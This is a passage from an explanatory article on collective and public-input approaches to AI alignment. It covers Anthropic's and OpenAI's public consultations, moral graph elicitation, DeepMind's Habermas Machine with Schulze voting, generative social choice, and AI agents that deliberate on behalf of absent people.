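Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Both models scored about 72 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85 per cent on school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53 per cent of comparisons.

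The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It was also more willing to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

However, the public model declined to answer political survey questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group in the United States, from very conservative to very liberal. This may not be a failure, because people can hold strong political opinions and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

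None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) still described this as an open question for models trained this way. The researchers also trained both models on the same harmful prompts. They suggest that prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better, since a principle about accessibility, for example, has little to do with most requests for harmful advice.

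Anthropic kept its own constitution afterwards. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this exercise, encouraging respect for disability rights.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the document, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a fuller attempt to consult the public.

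This time about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't read the Model Spec or propose rules.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure depends partly on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that the document leaves a lot open to interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading.

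Rankings of particular answers are less vague than a principle like "be respectful", but somebody has to work out which rule would explain them. OpenAI tried two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants wanted the AI to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But researchers can't read every response if there are very many participants.

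OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for a broad audience but declined to allow tailored political content. OpenAI's general explanation was that participants had judged individual answers without having to consider effects on society, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

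This concern is reasonable, because someone who wants help with a single leaflet may not think about what happens when every campaign can produce a million of them. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they had no chance to think about this and change their minds. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has least influence over the rules that override all the others. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a later OpenAI statement, lists collective alignment as one of the ways the company is investing in public feedback, though OpenAI still makes the final decision.

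### Discussion before the survey

Unlike the two exercises above, the Industry-Wide Forum let participants talk to each other. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held it in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The topic was AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India received briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and put questions to experts. Outside organizations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the materials for balance. The method, called Deliberative Polling, is meant to show what people would think about an issue if they had time and good information.

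Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive and low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries favoured agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it rather than guessing from location or language.

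These are more specific than most of the principles from Polis, and a company could build them into a product. But the Forum had no rule for turning opinions into decisions, and no company had promised to act on those opinions. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's account, updated in March 2026, names a product that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. It is hard to tell whether consulting the public made any difference when people ask for what a company already planned to do. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies. Its *Understanding AI Adoption* invited industry and researchers to a July 2026 symposium meant to lead to guidelines for agents.

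People can be wary of agents that spend money without having general confidence in human decision-makers. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organization stresses that the poll was not nationally representative.

### The case against preferences

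All three exercises assume that the task is to find out what people prefer and act on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this assumption "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

- People act, at least approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
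- To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences.
- To be aligned with many people, it should satisfy their combined preferences.

They reject all four. People make systematic mistakes, so inferring what someone wants from what they do requires a theory of their mistakes, which behaviour alone can't supply. A diner who loves fish and chooses well will always order it, but so will one who hates fish and chooses as badly as possible. We rule out the second explanation only because we already know something about people.

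People also form preferences by thinking about reasons and values, and recording only the preferences loses the reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure, but a good assistant would respond differently to each.

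Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can be rational without ranking every pair of options. For example, someone may see no common scale for comparing a life in medicine with a life in music. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a sadist's preferences can be consistent. If someone's preferences change over time or differ between work and home, it is unclear which ones an AI should match.

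Combining many people's preferences adds problems from social choice theory, including the incentive for people to misreport what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an annotator who says which of two answers is less harmful is applying a particular standard, and may still prefer the other answer overall.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For example, a student might want an AI to provide the answers to a take-home exam. But students, parents and teachers could probably agree that a tutor should explain the material and leave the exam to the student, and even this student might accept that as a rule for tutors. A tutor, a legal adviser and a companion could each follow different norms, so society wouldn't need a single ranking of everything.

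This works best for roles that people already understand. It gives less guidance on how an AI should divide a country's budget, where people disagree about who gets what. Someone would also have to decide whose agreement counts, and requiring everyone to agree would give a veto to anyone who benefits from having no rule.

### From a slogan to a value card

A group at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, has developed a more detailed method that collects people's values rather than their preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticises Polis for surfacing agreement on statements like "The AI should be fun", because two people who vote for that may have quite different things in mind. Such differences may help explain why the participants in Anthropic's exercise agreed so much. Huang and colleagues note that people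 may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion people use to make choices that is not merely a means to something else. If you're choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you check that it's open, and you may also want it to be quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

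The method, called moral graph elicitation, begins with an interview. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 shows the participant a difficult request that someone might send to ChatGPT. Participants in the study chose from three requests: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The participant says what the AI should consider when it replies. If the participant gives a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing it protects, or asks about a time they faced a similar choice or about someone they admire. The chatbot keeps returning to what the participant paid attention to when choosing.

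The chatbot then writes a value card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things for the AI to attend to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of real interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions. The participant can ask for changes. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, the software offers that one instead.

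One published interview shows both the appeal of this approach and a problem with it. The participant began with the slogan that abortion is murder, but later spoke more personally about a time in college when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion, and how scared they had been. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging other religions would violate their own faith. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide the AI's conversations with everyone. The participant, who insisted on the limit three times, eventually accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians". The transcript ends without that condition appearing on the card, which then went into a graph meant to guide a shared model.

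### Which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues relate the cards to each other by asking which values are wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They define value A as wiser than value B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B. This could be because A makes clear what was really important about B, or because A balances B against something else that matters.

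People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other. Participants see three such stories and say whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. In the homework case, participants accepted a move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", since both aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity produces it more effectively. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a different good.

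PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. Each value passes its score along its outgoing arrows, so that

$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{n} + d\sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{k(u)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values, $k(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge A wiser than each of three other values, and D wiser than A. If the three others score 1 each, A scores 3.55 and D scores 4.02. D wins with one arrow to A's three, because it inherits most of A's support. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, where an ordinary vote would choose someone average.

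However, the result can depend heavily on one judgment. Without the arrow from A to D, D's score would drop from 4.02 to 1. GPT-4 also chooses which pairs of values get a story, a power much like setting the agenda for a vote. The 85 values in the study form 3,570 possible pairs, and the final graph has 100 arrows, though many of the other pairs were surely not worth comparing.

### What the moral graph study found

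Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent finished with a card. Afterwards 89 per cent said they felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had a fair position in the graph. People whose first response was ideological were as satisfied as the others. Participants also rated the process more highly than comparable groups of 300 rated two Polis exercises, one on the same abortion question.

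These figures are encouraging, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and people may like a patient, attentive interviewer regardless of how their answers are later used. A 15-minute conversation about one's life is also very different from voting on a list of strangers' statements.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph could be used to identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 of the abortion interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, in 22 per cent of the interviews, was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This is what should happen if the method works, but the evidence covers only one value in one scenario, and the researchers decided what counted as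 expertise.

The graph contained only one small cycle, even on abortion. This is less surprising given that the question was how a chatbot should talk to someone considering an abortion. People who would never agree on an abortion law may well agree that she needs compassion and time to reflect.

The study didn't train a model on the graph. In 2025, Edelman and a larger group that included Zhi-Xuan broadened the idea into what they call thick models of value. These restrict what can count as a value, as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values people hold. A thick model might require that a value be part of living well, or that it improve on an earlier value in a way the person can recognize. The group wants to use these models in markets and regulation as well as in chatbots, but says they are still mostly theoretical.

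### Who decides what is wiser

A preferentist can reply that the moral graph still relies on preferences. Judging one value wiser than another ranks the two, so it is a preference about values. Majority voting on the arrows and PageRank on the graph together form an aggregation rule, which has the usual problems. Majorities can produce cycles of values just as they can produce cycles of policies, and the researchers found one such cycle and ignored its arrows.

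Someone also has to decide what "wiser" means. The researchers chose a philosophical definition, GPT-4 wrote stories designed to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and a majority of participants approved. A participant who thinks the supposedly wiser value is a mistake can be outvoted, as in any election, but here the result also labels them less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story with the same two values in reverse order. If they approved of that move too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing.

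Edelman and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Economists who want to leave out choices made under addiction or manipulation have to decide what counts as either, and preferences don't determine that. Even choosing which comparisons to ask about requires some idea of what matters to people. OpenAI had to choose its prompts, and Anthropic had to decide which statements were irrelevant. Every method relies on judgments like these, but the moral graph at least lets people inspect some of them, because anyone can trace a winning value back to the cards and votes behind it.

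People who can inspect a judgment may still be unable to overturn it, and this matters more as AI systems improve. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph by proposing new values and arrows for people to check. Such a system might find real moral insights, but it could also write a persuasive story for almost any arrow, and a majority vote on the story wouldn't show whether the insight was real.

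They also suggest that knowing the values behind people's preferences could help overcome the impossibility results of social choice theory, though they don't work out how. Knowing these values should help when a conflict rests on a misunderstanding or when a third value satisfies both sides. For conflicts that are really about power, they expect cycles and propose either separate models for different people or another method, such as voting. Separate models make sense for personal advice, but three groups that disagree about how to spend a country's surplus can't each have their own budget. They would again have to vote on cash, services and lower taxes.

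## An AI mediator that writes statements a group can agree on

When a group has to share one budget, a mediator can look for a new proposal that more members would accept than the options they started with, often by speaking to each side privately first. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained an AI system to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

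### From private opinions to a group statement

In most of the experiments, about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other. Each person had five minutes to write a short paragraph giving their view, usually with reasons. A language model read the paragraphs and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.

A second, smaller model then predicted how each person would rank the candidate statements. Like a chatbot's reward model, it learned from people's comparisons, but it also read each person's own paragraph, so it could predict a different ranking for each of the five people.

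The system used a voting rule called the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the predicted rankings. It repeated the whole procedure to get several winners, which the participants then ranked themselves, and the same rule determined the top statement. Each person wrote a private critique of that statement, and the language model used the critiques to write revised statements. The participants ranked those, then chose between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

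### How the Schulze method breaks a cycle

If one option beats every other in one-to-one votes, the Schulze method picks it. If the majorities go round in a circle, the method compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority:

$$p(X,Y) = \max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\ \min_{\text{links}}\ (\text{share preferring each option to the next})$$

Option X ranks above option Y if $p(X,Y)$ is larger than $p(Y,X)$. Suppose the three groups that disagree about their country's surplus now differ in size.

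| | Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | Cash, services, lower taxes |
| Group 2 | 35% | Services, lower taxes, cash |
| Group 3 | 25% | Lower taxes, cash, services |

Cash beats services with 65 per cent of the vote, services beat lower taxes with 75 per cent, and lower taxes beat cash with 60 per cent. The strongest chain from lower taxes to cash therefore has a strength of 60. The strongest chain from cash to lower taxes runs through services, with majorities of 65 and 75, and has a strength of 65, the smaller of the two. Cash wins because it finishes ahead of both lower taxes and services by 65 to 60.

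In effect, the method overrules the smallest of the three majorities. It is still subject to Arrow's theorem. If services weren't an option, lower taxes would beat cash, so the order of those two options still depends on a third option. When the groups are equally large, every chain is equally strong and the result is a three-way tie.

The DeepMind team wanted a rule under which near-copies of a statement don't split the vote. In the earlier example, adding a worse paraphrase of answer B made B beat A under the Borda rule. The Schulze method picks A with or without the paraphrase.

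### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the system with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six (439 people took part) and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

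The AI's statements were longer than the human mediators', but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The AI did modestly better than the human mediators, who were amateurs. Its speed may matter more in practice, because it took seconds and they took several minutes.

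The critiques helped. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They may have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the team ran another experiment with 245 people in which the AI wrote some of the later statements without using the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

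Groups also became less divided. The team measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three main samples, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the effect. But groups seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests the mediation process mattered more than who wrote the text.

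To measure minorities' influence, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

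However, participants' own views tended to move towards the majority. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a majority position once the text acknowledges their objections, but the study didn't test this. A statement's position on a line also can't show whether it includes the minority's actual reasons.

Finally, the team held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who together matched the UK population on several characteristics. Over three weekly sessions they discussed nine questions, without hearing from experts. Agreement rose again, and on some questions the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

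If many groups' views shift in the same direction, the cause could be bias in the AI system that writes all their statements. The researchers found no significant link between the side the statements favoured and the side people moved towards. But the estimated link was slightly positive, so a small influence remains possible.

### Older models and a three-way trade-off

These results date from 2023 and come from versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that is now several generations old. They probably understate how well a current system could write group statements, and perhaps also how much it could steer readers. But newer general models aren't necessarily better at this task. The specially trained Chinchilla system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that was given only a prompt.

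In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) considered how such a system might help with a trade-off that the political scientist James Fishkin described. A democratic process should include many people, give them equal influence and let them think the issue through, but it is hard to do all three at once. A referendum includes everyone equally but involves little discussion. Online forums let many people discuss an issue, but organized interests can dominate them. Deliberative Polls give participants an equal say and time to think, but are hard to run for very large groups.

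An AI mediator could make discussion much cheaper. The 2026 paper proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, with the mediator writing a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the statements at every level.

The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it could make things worse for scattered minorities. A view held by one person at every table has 100 supporters, but it disappears at the first level if each table's statement leaves it out. Combining all 1,000 opinions at once avoids this problem, but people would struggle to check the result, and a statement written to win broad endorsement might be short and bland.

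Equal influence also depends on the reward model predicting everyone's rankings equally well. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that language models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English, and suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) have since used the Schulze method with AI agents that stand in for absent participants.

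### One text or several

A single consensus text can hide lasting disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal. Officials might also read a carefully worded statement and conclude that a dispute is over.

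The DeepMind researchers reply that a group statement can set out what people agree on and where they still differ. Participants may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. This is reasonable, but the system favors statements that people will endorse, and they may endorse a vague statement as readily as an honest account of their dispute.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process that avoids the problem by summing up many opinions in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20.

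The process guarantees that the list won't completely ignore any group of 20 people who agree. Suppose some possible statement, whether or not anyone has written it, would get a rating of "excellent" or better from all 20. Then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they also rate "excellent" or better. In general, for $n$ people and $k$ statements, there is no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ such that

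$$u_i(\alpha) \geq \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

where $u_i$ gives person $i$'s ratings and $\omega(i)$ is the statement that represents them. This is a weaker promise than it may sound, because satisfying one member of the group is enough.

The process builds the list one statement at a time. A language model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the people still in the pool is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest then leave the pool, and the search repeats with those who remain.

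To see why the guarantee holds, we can take 20 people who would all rate some statement "excellent" and look at the first of them to leave. All 20 were in the pool until then, so the model could have chosen their statement. The statement it chose instead must also have at least 20 ratings of "excellent" or better, including one from the person who left.

The proof assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o ordered pairs of differing ratings correctly 87 per cent of the time. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proved that a modified process loses its guarantee only gradually as the model's errors grow.

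They also let the length of statements vary. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a list that gives both views equal space is misleading, so their rule gives the larger group nine tenths of the space. But a proportional list can be repetitive, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out.

Fish and colleagues tried their process on abortion in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents and produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. 84 of the 100 raters said their statement captured their view "excellently" or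 "exceptionally".

Asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78 people giving those ratings, but the more careful process did better on the guarantee. The researchers checked each list for groups whose members all preferred a statement from the other list, in the sense the guarantee forbids. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' list and nine for the simpler method's list, both well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

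A list like this describes disagreement without resolving it. For the surplus, it might show that some people want cash, others services and others lower taxes, and the government would still have to choose.

### Minority views in AI summaries

A government that receives thousands of comments may just ask a language model to summarize them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a Stanford working paper, tested how well this works. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from US participants on ten questions and had five language models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions, then rated how well a summary represented them and how neutral, informative and useful for policy it was.

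The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge, which then scored summaries by 18 models. The models consistently underrepresented minority positions, and the order in which they received the opinions also affected the summaries. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, although the correlation for the next-best judge, a general-purpose model, was about 0.20. The study is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of its exact size in any particular model.

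The Habermas Machine partly protects against this by predicting every participant's ranking and collecting their critiques. But the weight of 0.36 for minorities comes from groups of about five, in which the minority was one or two people. The Schulze method itself does not protect minorities from a consistent majority. Designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight, but they would have to decide how much.

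Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on statements written by other participants, alongside the AI's list, and the organizers would reject the list if any of those statements revealed a large enough group that the list had ignored. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck similarly argues that people should be able to trace an AI summary back to the original comments and contest it.

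### Agreement without authority

Even a statement that everyone in the group endorses may change nothing. Participants in the DeepMind experiments knew that no law depended on what they wrote, and Noveck warns that consultation without action makes people cynical. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* treats the fact that the statements are not binding as a safeguard, since people should remain free to reject what an AI system proposes. It also suggests using AI mediation where the people who agree on a text can put it into effect themselves, such as in drafting a party platform or running a neighbourhood association.

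Using the statements to make real decisions would create new problems. The system relies on people describing their views sincerely, but someone with a lot at stake could exaggerate their opinion to pull the statement towards it. Some people may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation that AI helped to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

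Any binding decision also leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call these people's willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of increasing it in an experiment with 181 people in the United States. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views. Some saw a display that placed other people along a scale of support for a policy and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Others had both or neither.

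Everyone voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and then saw a simulated decision that went against them. Among people who hadn't had the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, but it had no meaningful effect on support for the policies.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it weakened the display's effect on trust, from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, asking people for their views in depth could make them harder to satisfy when the decision goes against them.

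The experiment also shows why trust is a poor measure of whether a process is fair. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen which people to display so that the crowd's average support matched the result. Participants who saw this selected crowd trusted the decision more than those who saw no crowd. A government could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. To find out whether the display helps people judge a process, researchers would have to compare honest decisions with rigged ones and see if people trust the rigged ones less.

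## AI representatives that deliberate for absent people

An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, and most don't have time to do that for every decision that affects them. An AI representative is an AI agent that learns one person's views and speaks, votes or bargains for that person. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, Cooperative AI Foundation) gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most tenants are absent. If every tenant had an agent, they could all have some say in the decision.

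### What counts as representing someone

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that testing whether an agent says what its principal would have said is both too strict and too lenient. An agent can fail the test over differences in wording that often don't matter, or pass it despite small errors that can compound. For example, if an agent objects a little too mildly in the first round, everyone responds to a different draft in the second.

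They look at the result instead. An agent represents someone faithfully if the collective outcome is the one that would have followed had the person taken part, or at least one that is just as good for everybody on average. Let $\pi$ describe how the members of a group would behave, and $\tilde\pi$ the same group with agents in place of some members. Let $\tau$ be the decision procedure, and let $g(\omega)$ list how much each member gains from outcome $\omega$. In slightly simplified form, the agents' error is

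$$\max_{\tau}\ L\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g(\omega)\mid \pi,\tau\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[g(\omega)\mid \tilde\pi,\tau\big]\Big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the two lists. The maximum is over all the procedures the agents might face, so they have to do well in the worst of them. This matters because some procedures forgive almost anything. If one side leads a vote by 20, an agent that votes the wrong way changes nothing, and on that vote alone it would count as faithful.

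Jarrett and colleagues tested this on records of 1,662 discussions mediated by the Habermas Machine. They trained smaller versions of its language model, Chinchilla, to write each person's critique of the draft statement, then gave these critiques to the machine. The revised statements were about as good as the originals when the critiques came from the trained models, but significantly worse for the people concerned when they came from untrained ones.

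However, another model, rather than the participants, estimated how good the statements were. The agents could also read what each person had just written about the same question, which made their task much easier than speaking for someone who is absent. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents to simulate decisions, not to replace people in real ones.

### How Habermolt works

Low and Duys built Habermolt, a public platform where agents stand in for people. An agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text document that serves as its memory. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed not to hedge, and to admit when its memory gives no clear signal on a topic. If a user sends the agent to a particular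 deliberation, it first interviews them about that topic.

Every agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement for the whole group. The agents rank the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When an agent adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents reconsider it. Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

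When Low and colleagues analysed the platform in May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The researchers could not directly check whether the opinions were accurate, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

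This suggests that when the memory doesn't settle a question, the language model answers as it would have without the memory. Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). If anything, agents with longer memories gave slightly more typical opinions, with a correlation of 0.15 between memory length and similarity.

The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, against 766 written from memory. People who choose a topic and complete an interview about it may also already have more unusual views. And a distinctive opinion can still misrepresent what the user thinks.

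Interviews can also distort people's views. Low and Duys imagine an agent interviewing a parent about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

### Statements that people accept and statements they can use

A winning statement on Habermolt has to appeal to many agents, so it tends to use general language. A statement that specifies who must do what, and by when, gives some agents a reason to rank it lower. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using opinions from ten deliberations and two AI models as judges.

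To assess representativeness, the judges decided whether each statement or a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions better represented each agent's user. They scored usability from 1 to 5. A bare principle such as "We must prioritise ethical AI" gets 1, and a commitment specific enough for an official to draft a regulation from gets 4.

| | Preferred to baseline, GPT-5.4 mini | Preferred to baseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Usability, GPT-5.4 mini | Usability, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
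|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winner | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between the two qualities or combine two methods. But the judges' ratings differed on how well a specific statement represents people. GPT-5.4 mini rated it much less representative than the baseline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it almost as representative as Habermolt's winner and far more usable. Real users would have to rate the statements to settle this. Still, Habermolt's winners were so vague even though the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low.

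One suggested remedy is to have a model rewrite the winner in more specific terms. But people are most likely to disagree about the details, so the agents would need to rank the rewritten version too.

### How an agent gains influence

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They had agents represent simulated people, or personas, and write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The agents always reached agreement in the earliest possible round. In 90 per cent of cases, a persona found the rule it most wanted in its own group's policy, but in 69 per cent it also found that rule in an unrelated group's policy.

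To create real conflict, the researchers made the agents divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, protecting human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. Each of the five agents interviewed its persona, then sent one message per round. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafted the group's budget. The agents did not vote, so their views were in effect combined according to the Policy Writer's interpretation of the discussion.

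They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its persona wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage the persona wanted for priority $i$, and $q_i$ is the percentage the group gave it. If a persona wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the similarity is 80.

In 6,000 deliberations among agents based on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0. The budgets of other groups on the same topic scored 68.8, so having an agent in the room was worth about 6.2 points. But the persona's instructions to its agent also mattered:

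- Asking for messages of 100 words instead of 5 was worth about 3.4 points.
- Asking for the least cooperative behaviour instead of the most cooperative was worth about 3.1.
- Having the agent state the persona's preferences in numbers was worth about 2.5.

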